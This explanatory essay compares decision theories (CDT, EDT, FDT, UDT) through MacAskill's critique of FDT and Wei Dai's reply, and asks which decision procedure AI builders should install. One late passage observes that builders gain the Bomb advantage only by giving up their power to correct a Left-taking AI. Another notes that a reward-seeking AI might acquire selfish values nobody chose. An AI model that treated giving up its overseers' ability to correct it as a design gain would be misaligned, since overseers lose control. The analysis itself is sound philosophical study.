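# Does choosing an AI's decision procedure require a criterion of rightness? MacAskill, Wei Dai and functional decision theory

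## What did MacAskill and Wei Dai each say?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Philosophers who work on it mostly look for a *criterion of rightness*, a standard for what makes an act (or anything else under assessment) right or rational. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) came to the subject with a more practical concern, because whoever builds a machine that makes decisions has to give it a *decision procedure*, the rules or algorithm it follows. It is unclear how the two projects bear on each other, and in particular whether anyone can pick a good procedure for an AI without first having a criterion of rightness. In September 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill stressed the distinction between criteria and procedures in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a long post attacking a theory that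 many AI safety researchers favour. Wei Dai, who had devised a close relative of that theory, commented on the post that functional decision theory may fail for humans and still suit AIs.

### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

Both writers assume that their readers know Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

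The standard way to value an act A is to multiply its utility in each possible state of the world S by the probability of S given A, then add up the results: Σ P(S given A) × U(A, S), summed over all S. The dispute is over what "given A" should mean.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what would happen if the agent were to bring it about, so only the act's effects count. In Newcomb's problem, the million is already in the box or not. Either way, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, so a follower of CDT takes both.

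Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of S given that the agent does A. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing is strong evidence that the box is empty, so its expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes one box.

Functional decision theory (FDT) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the paper that MacAskill criticises. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that anyone runs or models that algorithm. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes FDT agents as asking which output of their decision function, rather than which physical action, would lead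 to the best outcome. If Newcomb's predictor worked by modelling the agent's algorithm, then if the algorithm outputs "one box", the model did too, and the million is probably there. So followers of FDT take one box, as followers of EDT do. The two theories recommend different choices when a correlation has nothing to do with the algorithm. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. Followers of EDT abstain, since smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke, because neither the act nor the algorithm's output affects the lesion.

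Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a policy, which is a complete plan of what to do in response to each thing it might observe. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior, meaning its probabilities before any observation, and follows that policy whatever it later observes. The LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT* sums up the idea as "You're all your copies at once".

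A variant of Newcomb's problem shows the effect of this refusal to update. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the large one only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An agent who follows CDT or EDT and sees a full box will take everything, because it already knows what the boxes contain. The predictor can foresee this, so such agents nearly always find the large box empty and get only $1,000. The policy of leaving the $1,000 is worth close to $1 million by the prior, and agents running UDT or FDT follow it. Wei Dai has described FDT as MIRI's variant of UDT, and the two are interchangeable for the cases below.

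### MacAskill's post

MacAskill, one of the founders of the effective altruism movement, published the critique on 13 September 2019 on the forum LessWrong, where he had also posted a short piece on Newcomb's problem in 2013. The researcher Carl Shulman had suggested a way for him to address a long-running disagreement without spending much time on it. The rationality community, meaning the people around LessWrong and MIRI, takes FDT and its variants very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not and had rarely explained why in public. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had done so in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he published his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had recommended major revisions, but the journal's editors rejected the paper. MacAskill apologised that his note was sloppier than a philosophy paper, said that he was not much of a decision theorist,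 and asked readers to take the post as a sign of respect.

MacAskill's leading objection is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor forecast the choice by running a simulation of the agent and watching what it did. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. Her failure rate is 1 in a trillion trillion. She also wrote a note explaining that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the only person left in the universe, has a happy life, and will never again meet another agent or face a choice that someone has predicted. It therefore has no reason to protect a reputation or a habit that would be useful on other occasions.

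Under CDT and EDT, the right choice is obviously Right. MacAskill says that under FDT it is Left, because if the agent's algorithm were to output "Left", it would also have output "Left" in the predictor's simulation, so there would be no bomb and the agent would save $100. Someone whose policy is to take Left even after seeing the bomb burns to death once in a trillion trillion such problems and otherwise pays nothing, while someone whose policy is to take Right pays $100 practically every time. Before the prediction is made, the Left policy is therefore better unless burning to death is as bad as losing about $10²⁶. But the agent in the story chooses after the prediction, with the bomb in plain view.

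MacAskill generalizes from the case to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When an agent is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff, it should choose the act with the highest payoff. Such a choice involves no uncertainty, so it doesn't require expected utility theory. He thinks that any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and FDT does not. He anticipates the objection that a good reasoner is never quite certain of an empirical fact. He answers that on some views of evidence, a reasoner is certain of whatever belongs to its evidence, and that one could in any case state a similar principle for near-certainty.

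Many commenters did not accept the principle. Several brought up Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard case where someone stranded in the desert meets a driver who is an excellent judge of character. The driver will give a lift only to someone who will pay $1,000 on reaching town. Once in town, the hitchhiker is certain to be safe and paying gains them nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs forbids it. A hitchhiker who can be counted on to obey the principle therefore never gets the lift. Vaniver, a commenter who worked at MIRI, offered a milder example. A good predictor offers someone a bet on a fair coin, in which they win $2 or lose $1. If the predictor loses, it pays only if it predicts that the other person would have paid after losing. Someone who has lost gains nothing by handing over the dollar, so Guaranteed Payoffs again forbids it. Yet a person who would hand it over gains an average of 50 cents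 per bet, while a person who would not can never collect. Vaniver compared MacAskill's treatment of Bomb to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed, when the fair test is what they knew when they boarded.

These examples show that agents who obey Guaranteed Payoffs do worse in some situations, but not that paying is rational once the agent is in town. MacAskill had already answered that it can be rational to be the sort of person who pays even though the payment itself is irrational. The plane comparison is also inexact, because the passengers do not know about the crash when they board, whereas the agent in Bomb can see the bomb when reaching for the box. Neither side has persuaded the other since. In June 2026, the Substack essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* referred readers to MacAskill's critique. Nine days later, *Reframing LessWrong-style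 decision theory as commitment* opened by retelling Bomb and suggested treating the troublesome choices as cooperation with one's past self.

MacAskill had other objections, which he thought defenders might be able to meet with "very major work". A predictor need not model anybody's algorithm. If Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, a predictor can do better than chance just by knowing someone's nationality. In that version of Newcomb's problem, FDT apparently recommends two-boxing, contrary to the intuition that made the theory attractive. Some commenters were happy to accept this, since no choice of boxes makes an English person Scottish. He also argued that there is no sharp line between a predictor and a physical process that happens to correlate with the choice, so a tiny change to the process could change what FDT recommends. Finally, he doubted that there is any fact about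 which algorithm a physical object is running. He imagined a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever a familiar one prints none, and the reverse. Whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on what people in that country take the sign to mean.

### The charge that FDT answers a different question

MacAskill discusses criteria and procedures in Section VII of the post. Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on the claim that FDT gets more utility than its rivals. MacAskill finds this hard to assess, and he explains why using some distinctions from moral philosophy, which he credits to Toby Ord's doctoral thesis.

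An *evaluative focal point* is the kind of thing that a theory assesses. Acts are the usual choice, but a theory can also assess characters, motives, dispositions or sets of rules, either directly or indirectly. The philosopher Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, for example, assesses sets of rules directly, by their consequences, and acts indirectly, by whether they conform to the best set of rules. On that view, the right act is sometimes not the one with the best consequences.

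MacAskill also distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure, using chess as an example. Checkmate is the standard for who has won, but a player who thought about nothing else would lose. The player does better with advice such as keeping the queen back early on. Similarly, an act utilitarian holds that right acts are those that produce the most wellbeing, but may still advise people to follow simple rules like being kind to their families. Some people would even become worse by utilitarian standards if they learned that utilitarianism was true.

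MacAskill then collects the passages where the FDT paper appeals to utility. Some refer to utility averaged over many repetitions of one dilemma, others to utility in practice, or in a class of "fair" problems that Yudkowsky and Soares admit they cannot define. Most often, though, the paper compares agents. It says, for instance, that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, "because FDT agents get more of what they want out of life". MacAskill takes the usual claim to be that an agent who runs FDT will get the most utility over a lifetime. On that reading, Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for the best decision procedure and then counting an act as rational when it conforms to that procedure. CDT and EDT, by contrast, are criteria that apply directly to acts. FDT is then "not playing the same game", and he finds it odd to compare the three as rivals.

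MacAskill says only that it was not clear to him what FDT is supposed to assess, and the quotations support him, since they suggest several different answers. His objection is weaker if it means that nobody may propose a criterion that refers to procedures. Hooker's theory does roughly that in ethics, and MacAskill mentions a comparable rule-based theory as another way to capture the spirit of FDT. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who had read a draft, replied at length that there is a coherent sense in which FDT is optimal.

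Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for the best decision procedure, MacAskill thinks that FDT is not it. Which procedure does best depends on the world, and in a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, a parent should hope that their child follows almost any other procedure. It also depends on computing power. No human brain could work through the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, and he says he is glad to use rough rules of thumb. He prefers to keep causal expected utility as the standard and apply it to dispositions and procedures as well as acts, a view he calls global CDT.

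In the post's conclusion, MacAskill applies this to AI. He says that anyone who seriously asks which procedure is best for an agent to run, "or 'what should we code into an AI?'", will get an answer far messier than any of the three theories, and that it will depend on particular facts about the world and on the agent's computing resources. So he does not propose building AIs that run CDT, though a reader could easily assume he does, since he has causal sympathies and is criticizing FDT.

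### Wei Dai's comment

Wei Dai began by granting that a version of the Bomb argument works, at least when UDT is applied to humans rather than AIs, and said that this version may partly drive MacAskill's intuition. Wei Dai wrote about UDT because it was the more familiar theory, and presumed that the points carry over to FDT.

The comment then points out a gap in MacAskill's story. He says that the predictor ran a simulation and watched what it did, but he does not say whether the simulation saw a bomb in Left.

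Suppose the simulated agent saw no bomb. Then it took Left, as anyone would, and the predictor should have left the box empty. An agent who nevertheless sees a bomb can conclude that this is the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor made a mistake. Taking Right is then sensible, and UDT recommends it. A policy can assign different acts to different observations, and here the prediction depends only on the response to an empty box. The policy "Left if there is no bomb, Right if there is" therefore keeps the full benefit of a favourable prediction and avoids being burned. On this reading, Bomb is not an objection to UDT.

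Now suppose the simulation did see a bomb. Then someone who sees a bomb cannot tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. Wei Dai imagines how a selfish person would reason. If I am the simulation, my choice makes no difference to me, because the simulation ends as soon as I have chosen. If I am the real person, taking Left will burn me to death. So I should take Right. This reasoning holds however small the chance of being the real person, because the choice affects this agent only in that case.

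An agent running UDT cannot reason like this, because UDT needs a utility function that gives a value to each possible history of the world. A history might record that the simulation chose Left, that the predictor set no bomb, and that a person walked away with $100 saved, but it has no pointer marking one of the figures in it as "me". Philosophers call a history with such a pointer centred, and values that depend on the pointer *indexical values*. The selfish person in Wei Dai's example has indexical values, caring about the real human being if "that is me" but not if "I am the simulation", although the history is the same either way. Without the pointer, the real person's welfare counts whoever is choosing, and a simulation that takes Left benefits the real person. In Wei Dai's words, UDT "essentially forces an agent to be altruistic to its copies", and so it cannot give the intuitively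 correct answer, Right.

Wei Dai wrote that humans plausibly have selfish values of this sort among their other values, and that a decision theory for humans should perhaps be able to handle them. But in Wei Dai's view it does not seem to make sense to give an AI such values, so UDT "seems fine (at least as far as this issue is concerned)" as a theory of how an ideal AI would decide.

The qualification in brackets matters because Wei Dai was defending UDT against only one objection. The claim is also about what designers should aim for. Another commenter remarked that an agent pursuing its own reward signal looks much like a selfish agent in Wei Dai's sense, which suggests that an AI could end up with indexical values that nobody chose. Wei Dai's comment also depends on the predictor using a simulation that could wonder whether it is real. A predictor that relied on statistics would leave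 no such doubt, although one reader suggested that any accurate enough model of a conscious agent would have to be conscious too.

The main challenge in the discussion below the comment came from a reader who argued that even a selfish person would want to make a binding promise, before opening their eyes, to choose Left, so perhaps the pull towards Right only reflects a failure to have made that promise. The reply was that this is true, but the person made no such promise, and given their values it is hard to see why choosing Right now would be irrational. The reader then proposed that the person could adopt UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counts only those copies who saw the bomb and had made no promise. The reply was that this would lead to Right, but it would also replace the person's selfishness with a different and possibly rather alien kind. Someone might want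 to think about that for a long time first, and humans have no technology for making such a change binding.

Wei Dai's comment doesn't mention MacAskill's distinction between criteria and procedures. Instead, it distinguishes between humans and AIs on the basis of their values. The phrase "how AIs should ideally make decisions" could describe a procedure to install or a standard for judging what an AI does, and Wei Dai had no occasion to say which. MacAskill had warned that he was unlikely to have time for the comments, and the thread contains no reply from him to Wei Dai.

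Wei Dai returned to the subject in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), published four years to the day after MacAskill's post. Wei Dai's list of unsolved problems begins with indexical values, which are "not reflectively consistent", meaning that an agent who has them would want to change them. Suppose that someone is about to be duplicated, and that one of the two resulting people, picked at random, will be able to give up $1 so that the other gets $10. Beforehand, the person should want the offer accepted, since it is worth $4.50 on average to whichever of the two they turn out to be. Afterwards, the one who receives the offer will keep the dollar if they care only about "me". UDT "solves" this (the scare quotes are Wei Dai's) by assuming that the agent has no such values. But humans seem to have them, and Wei Dai did not know what to do about that, or whether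 UDT was even on the right track. Wei Dai's post also suggests that MIRI might have interested more academic philosophers by presenting this work as a source of new puzzles rather than presenting FDT as a clear advance.

In another LessWrong discussion, someone proposed that an "FDT" agent values all its copies equally while a "CDT" agent values only the one it finds itself to be, so the whole dispute comes down to preferences and the question of which is more rational is mostly semantic. Wei Dai thought this was a fair point and that it explains why many people find UDT counterintuitive, but he did not accept that the disagreement is only about words. UDT, however, does not require an agent to value its copies equally, and lets it weight them however it likes as long as the weights do not change with what the agent observes.

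A third participant objected that values come from the utility function, not the decision theory. Two psychological twins in a prisoner's dilemma who each care only about going free will still cooperate under FDT, because each knows that the other will decide the same way. So preferences cannot be the entire difference between the theories. The diagnosis could still be right about Bomb and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where one copy has to accept a loss so that others can gain.

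Wei Dai also calls it unsatisfactory for humans, who have indexical values, to simply use CDT. As soon as people could modify themselves, those who used CDT would have an incentive to give up both CDT and their indexical values.

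## Why would ranking decision procedures need a criterion of rightness?

In MacAskill's chess example, players do better with practical advice than by thinking only of checkmate. The example also suggests why a ranking of procedures depends on a standard. Keeping the queen back early on is good advice because players who follow it checkmate their opponents more often. It would be bad advice in a game where the aim was to lose all one's pieces. Similarly, a utilitarian judges a rule like "almost never lie" by how much wellbeing results when people follow it, even though, as MacAskill points out, someone who has never heard of utilitarianism could in principle act rightly by its standard in every decision.

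Chess players, however, agree on what counts as winning. CDT, EDT and UDT differ on the comparable question of what it means for a choice to do well by the chooser's own values. So the chess example supports the claim that a ranking needs some standard, but it doesn't show which one to choose.

### The distinction in ethics

Utilitarians needed the distinction because critics kept objecting that nobody could apply their theory in practice. Bales (1971) replied in *Act-utilitarianism* that such critics confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. Henry Sidgwick had made much the same point in the nineteenth century, writing that the end which supplies the criterion need not "always be the end at which we consciously aim".

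Toby Ord's doctoral thesis, *Beyond action*, which MacAskill cites, begins with the more serious charge that consequentialism, the view that rightness depends on outcomes, might defeat itself, because people who adopted it would produce bad outcomes. Ord takes up the classical utilitarians' answer that consequentialism requires people to use whichever decision procedure will produce the best outcome, which need not be naive calculation. On this view, the same standard applies to acts and decision procedures.

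According to Ord's *How to be a consequentialist about everything* (2008), act-consequentialists hold that an act is right if and only if it would lead to a better outcome than any available alternative. Rule-consequentialists hold that an act is right if and only if it complies with the rules whose widespread adoption would lead to the best outcome. The two views disagree whenever breaking one of those rules would do more good on a particular occasion. Global consequentialists assess acts, rules, motives and everything else directly by their consequences. Derek Parfit extended the idea even to eye colour and the climate.

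Ord adds that things have consequences only in some role. The best motives for Jane to have may differ from the best ones for her to aspire to or to renounce. Likewise, the best decision procedure for a company to install in an AI may not be the best one for the finished AI to adopt for itself. Something can also be the best candidate for a role that nothing should fill. If killing Helen would do less harm than killing anyone else, she is the best person for Maxwell to kill, but he ought to kill nobody. Similarly, the best of several procedures might be one that nobody ought to build.

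### The argument in steps

MacAskill does not turn these distinctions into an explicit argument about building AIs. One can reconstruct such an argument as follows.

1. Building an AI that runs a certain procedure is an act, and the builders have alternatives, including building nothing. *This step is reconstruction.*
2. Builders who choose a procedure because it is the best one need a standard that makes some procedures better than others. *MacAskill assumes this when he proposes to assess procedures by their expected utility, but he does not state it as a premise.*
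3. "It gets the most utility" is not a complete standard until one says whose utility counts, which kind of expectation to use, from what moment to calculate it, and over which problems. *MacAskill says that the phrase is ambiguous and gives examples of most of these gaps. The list of four is reconstruction.*
4. Filling the gaps means taking a position on questions that divide CDT, EDT and UDT. *MacAskill says this about expected utility: supporters of each theory claim that their choice gets more of it, and the dispute is over how to understand the term.*
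5. So builders who rank procedures already rely on a criterion of rightness, whether or not they have stated one. *This conclusion is reconstruction.*

The argument relies mostly on the claim that "the most utility" leaves a lot unspecified, so it helps to consider each gap separately.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend FDT partly because its followers get more of what they want. But an AI's builders want it to bring about what the builders want, and an AI that is excellent at satisfying its own preferences is good for them only if they share those preferences.

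Whether expected value is understood causally or evidentially matters even in MacAskill's own discussion. He writes that if his child might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she adopts EDT. A commenter under his post, assuming that he meant the smoking lesion case, objected that the child either has the gene or lacks it, and that no decision theory she follows can change this. The objection is good if procedures are ranked by what they cause. MacAskill's hope makes sense only if they are ranked by how good the news would be that she follows them, which is an evidential standard. By the causal standard he defends one section later, he should want her to smoke if she enjoys it. Moral philosophers seldom need to make this distinction. Elliott Thornley, for example, describes a form of global consequentialism that assesses a set of motives by the expected value of having them.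 For most questions about human motives, it makes no difference whether "expected" is read causally or evidentially.

The choice of moment came up when Abram Demski told MacAskill that, for FDT, utility should mean expected utility by the prior of the decision problem. MacAskill replied that he might expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then taste both and find that he prefers hummus. The prior favours avocado, yet he should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that the prior is for ranking policies, and that even by the prior, "choose whichever I turn out to like" beats "choose avocado no matter what". This answers the counterexample, since nobody is predicting the choice of sandwich and the best policy is to use the new information. In Bomb, however, the best policy by the prior differs from the best act after reading the note, so one has to decide which matters.

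As for the range of problems, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an "alphabetical decision theory" that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. It does very well if a predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it. They set such cases aside as unfair, because the predictor rewards a way of deciding rather than the decision. That is reasonable in an argument about rationality, but builders have to care about whatever problems their AI will meet, including unfair ones.

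*Functional Decision Theory* fills these gaps differently in different places. Its abstract offers a "normative principle for action", which sounds like a criterion for acts. Its overview describes a rational agent as one who follows a certain decision procedure. Elsewhere, the paper uses the averages over repeated dilemmas that MacAskill noted. In another passage he quotes, it accepts "low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations" if the agent's policy does better across the other worlds she might have been in.

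These standards can give different answers. Repetition alone may change what is best in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor learns from earlier rounds, taking one box today helps cause a full box tomorrow, so even a follower of CDT has a reason to take one box. MacAskill's complaint about ambiguity is therefore justified, although Demski's proposal shows that a defender of FDT can remove much of the ambiguity by choosing one standard and keeping to it.

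### Bomb from the builders' side

Suppose a team must choose between two AIs before the predictor makes her forecast. One takes Left even after reading the note about the bomb, and the other takes Right. Assume the predictor shows her simulation the same note and bomb. (Wei Dai's comment dealt with the case where she shows the simulation an empty box.) Let V be the loss in dollars if the bomb goes off.

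The comparison comes out as it did for policies. Building the Left-taker is better as long as its expected loss is below the $100 that the Right-taker pays:

V × 10⁻²⁴ < $100, or V < $10²⁶.

Even if the explosion did a billion billion dollars' worth of damage, the expected loss would be a ten-thousandth of a cent.

This is a causal calculation, because the team acts before the predictor does, and the team's code helps to determine what the simulation does and whether the predictor plants a bomb. A commenter under MacAskill's post similarly argued that, in Newcomb's problem, deciding to build a one-boxing agent causes both the agent to take one box and the predictor to fill it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a human follower of CDT two binding commitments, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem, made before the prediction, and one not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. She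 would readily accept the first, which makes the million much more likely, and refuse the second, which does nothing for her health. So causal reasoning can favour a procedure that departs from CDT in some problems and agrees with it in others.

Suppose that the team builds the Left-taker and the predictor makes her mistake. The AI reads the note. Taking Left will cost V, taking Right will cost $100, and nothing the AI does can remove the bomb. Under CDT, it is irrational for the AI to take Left, even though under CDT it was rational for the team to build an AI that would do so.

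MacAskill's global CDT accepts both verdicts because it applies the causal standard to programs and acts alike. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. This could be because other people can tell what sort of person one is, or because cooperating brings more opportunities to cooperate. He rejects the label "rational irrationality" because the disposition is rational and only the act it produces is irrational. In Bomb, the team chooses between programs before the prediction, while the AI chooses between boxes afterwards. These are different options with different effects, so the two verdicts do not contradict each other.

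In a forum discussion in November 2019, the researcher Ben Garfinkel introduced notation that distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. R_CDT is the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. P_CDT is the procedure of taking only actions that are rational according to R_CDT. Someone can believe R_CDT and, for that reason, refuse to build an AI that runs P_CDT. Garfinkel, who was sympathetic to CDT, took this position and knew of no supporter of CDT who wanted AIs that always act on it.

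He also noticed that R_CDT can favour one procedure for building into an AI and another for the AI to adopt, much as Ord's roles would suggest. In the twin prisoner's dilemma of *Functional Decision Theory*, two agents who reason identically get $1 million each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A team that builds both twins and wants both to do well should make them cooperate, since its decision settles what each of them does. But if one twin already exists and is choosing a procedure for itself, R_CDT favours a procedure that defects, because the choice has no effect on the other twin and defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the other does.

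Such divided verdicts make some philosophers uneasy. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker thinks that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules, but that doing so can be problematic if their criterion of rightness gives rules no place. In *Global consequentialism*, Greaves (2020) defends the global view against what she describes as the most common objection to it, that it is inconsistent.

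The blog post *local evaluation* (2009) raises the opposite worry, that the global view may add nothing to act consequentialism. Calling a character best when having it brings about the best outcome sounds like a tautology. The worry seems right for the builders' purposes. Building an AI is already an act, so a criterion for acts is enough to recommend the Left-taker, and the team does not need a separate theory of right procedures. The argument in steps needs only some criterion that applies to the act of building, which does not have to be global CDT.

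### Could preferences and predictions be enough?

Engineers often choose between designs without settling what makes a choice rational. A team that knows which outcomes it prefers, and can predict what each AI would lead to, could apparently just build the one whose results it likes best. There may also be no correct criterion. Garfinkel allowed for this possibility, because the idea of a criterion of rightness might not correspond to anything in the world. Another participant in that discussion suggested that the case could resemble voting, where no system satisfies every reasonable demand.

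A milder version of Bomb shows a limit of this approach, because the same data support opposite rankings depending on which runs the team counts. One commenter under MacAskill's post thought that tiny chances of horrible deaths confuse people, and proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. Suppose the predictor errs once in a hundred times, and the team tests each AI in 10,000 runs. The AI that takes Left pays the fine in about 100 runs, an average of $10 a run, while the AI that takes Right loses about $100 a run. But if the team counts only the runs in which there was a fine in Left, the AI that takes Left loses $1,000 each time and the one that takes Right loses $100.

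The team doesn't need a theory of rationality to decide which runs to count. It is choosing before the prediction and doesn't know which kind of run lies ahead, so it has an ordinary practical reason to count them all. Its own preferences determine whose utility matters, and its forecasts about the world determine which problems to consider. The team can therefore fill three of the four gaps in "the most utility" without appealing to a true criterion, which concedes a lot to the objection.

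The kind of expectation is harder to settle in this way. To predict "the results of building this AI", the team must ask either what building it would cause or what is likely given that the team builds it. The answers differ when the decision is evidence of something it does not cause, for example that a rival team that thinks similarly is building the same thing. Two teams could then agree about every fact and about how good each outcome would be, and still build different AIs. The team therefore also needs a rule for combining its preferences about outcomes with its predictions, and CDT and EDT are competing rules of that kind.

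Someone who denies that there are facts about rationality can accept this and treat the rule as another of the builders' attitudes, which no fact makes correct. The argument then shows only that builders need a standard they are willing to use to rank procedures, not that the standard must be true. MacAskill's complaint about "the most utility" still holds, since builders can't rank anything by an incomplete standard, whether or not there are facts about rationality. But his verdict that the AI acts irrationally when it takes Left is no longer a statement of fact. It only expresses what someone who cares about causal effects would want the AI to do once the bomb is in view. Builders who felt that way, and could still intervene, would switch the AI to Right. But a predictor who foresaw the intervention would have put the bomb in Left, so the builders would have to give up the power to correct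 a Left-taking AI to get its advantage.

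## When does the criterion change which AI one should build?

The criterion often makes no difference to which AI one should build. Suppose a team builds an AI to face Newcomb's problem, and the 99% accurate predictor examines the finished AI before filling the boxes. By the same calculation as before, a one-boxing AI earns $990,000 on average and a two-boxing AI earns $11,000.

A designer who judges acts by CDT (a "CDT designer") builds the one-boxer because the AI's code causes the forecast. An EDT designer builds it because having built a one-boxer is strong evidence that the box is full. An FDT designer builds it because the forecast depends on the design both causally and in FDT's sense. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability p, the one-boxer averages p × $1,000,000 and the two-boxer averages (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so the one-boxer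 does better whenever p is above 50.05%.

### Designers who reject their own theory

Parfit's hitchhiker, the case that commenters raised against Guaranteed Payoffs, gives the same agreement with a twist. *Functional Decision Theory* attaches figures to it. Being left in the desert costs the equivalent of $1,000,000, and the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether a promise to pay the $1,000 is a lie. Consider an AI in the hitchhiker's position:

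- An AI that would pay gets the ride 99% of the time and loses $1,000, and otherwise loses $1,000,000. Its average loss is $10,990.
- An AI that would not pay gets a free ride 1% of the time, and otherwise loses $1,000,000. Its average loss is $990,000.

All three designers build the AI that pays, but an AI running CDT or EDT would not pay once it was safely in town. The CDT and EDT designers therefore both have to install a decision procedure other than the theory they use to judge the design. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the EDT designer could have installed EDT.

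A blackmail case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) puts EDT designers in that position again. An AI that invests in shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. He sends the AI a demand for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and he predicts that it will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. The message explains all this. An AI running EDT pays, because once it has the message, paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal. It loses about $100.2 million on average, because it receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. An AI that refuses loses only the $150 million when there is a scandal, an average of $600,000. An EDT designer who calculates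 this before the researcher makes his prediction will build the AI that refuses.

Cases like these led Garfinkel to conclude that the criteria philosophers propose mostly imply the same choice of AI, so people working on AI safety probably have no pressing need to settle which criterion is correct. A defender of FDT in the same discussion replied that MIRI studied decision theory to understand what good decision-making is, not mainly to choose an algorithm for an AI. The strange behaviour of CDT and EDT suggested to its researchers that something basic was missing. That is a reason to continue the research, but it does not show that different criteria would lead us to build different AIs.

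### When the prediction comes before the AI

The criteria do recommend different AIs if the order of events changes. Suppose the predictor fills the boxes before the team writes any code. She has studied the team closely and is 99% accurate at predicting which kind of AI such a team will build.

For a CDT designer, no one can now influence what is in the opaque box. If q is the probability that it contains the million, a one-boxer has an expected payoff of q × $1,000,000 and a two-boxer has an expected payoff of q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The two-boxer is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the CDT designer builds it. For an EDT designer, deciding on a one-boxer is still strong evidence that the box is full, so the expected payoffs are still $990,000 for a one-boxer and $11,000 for a two-boxer.

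The FDT designer agrees with the EDT designer if the predictor modelled the team's reasoning, because the predictor's model then contains a counterpart of the decision about what to build. If the predictor instead relied on a statistic, such as the habits of teams in a certain country, the FDT designer agrees with the CDT designer, as in MacAskill's example of the Scots and the English.

The CDT designer can grant that teams who build one-boxers in this situation nearly always end up richer, but will still insist that this particular team would lose $1,000 by building one, because its box is already full or empty. This is the difference between causal and evidential expectations that the previous section left unresolved.

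Designers who accept CDT and designers who reject it disagree only when somebody anticipated their own choice and they can no longer causally affect what that person did about it. Choosing too late to have that effect is not enough by itself to make them disagree. Soares and Fallenstein, who reject CDT, discuss two identical programs about to play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. They agree with CDT that someone who can rewrite one program after the copying should make it defect, because the other copy's choice has no connection with the rewriting.

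Such cases may seem contrived, because people rarely base large decisions on a forecast of an AI that does not exist yet. A more natural case is the earlier one of rival teams that think alike, if each has to decide how its AI should treat the others' AIs. An EDT designer may then have a reason, which a CDT designer lacks, to build a cooperative AI. Garfinkel became less confident as the discussion went on. He still thought all the criteria favour one-boxing AIs in typical Newcomb problems, but he allowed that they might diverge on cooperation without causal contact.

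### Son of CDT and Retro Blackmail

A designer who favors CDT might hope to avoid these questions by installing CDT and letting the AI improve itself, expecting an intelligent system to notice that its decision procedure was losing money. Soares and Fallenstein examine this proposal and find that CDT leads an agent to rewrite itself, but only partly.

They imagine a CDT agent that will soon be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent can rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy. It does so because the change would cause both copies to cooperate, and it therefore expects 2 instead of 1. If it misses that opportunity and gets another after the copying, each copy leaves itself unchanged and defects, because it now treats the other's behaviour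 as causally separate from its own.

The successor that a CDT agent would choose, which people on LessWrong call "son of CDT", therefore acts as the original agent would have wanted to commit it to act, but only in problems where others copy or examine its code after the rewriting. In problems that began earlier, it still acts like a CDT agent.

Garfinkel thought that son of CDT would coordinate with others in fewer cases than some critics supposed. One critic had described a woman who adopts it at 20 and then coordinates her vote with like-minded friends, but only to the extent that they became alike after she turned 20. Garfinkel doubted that she would take the resemblance into account at all, because changing her own rule does not cause her friends to vote differently. That seems right when nobody reads or copies her rule. The copied agent gains by rewriting itself only because its copy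 inherits the new code.

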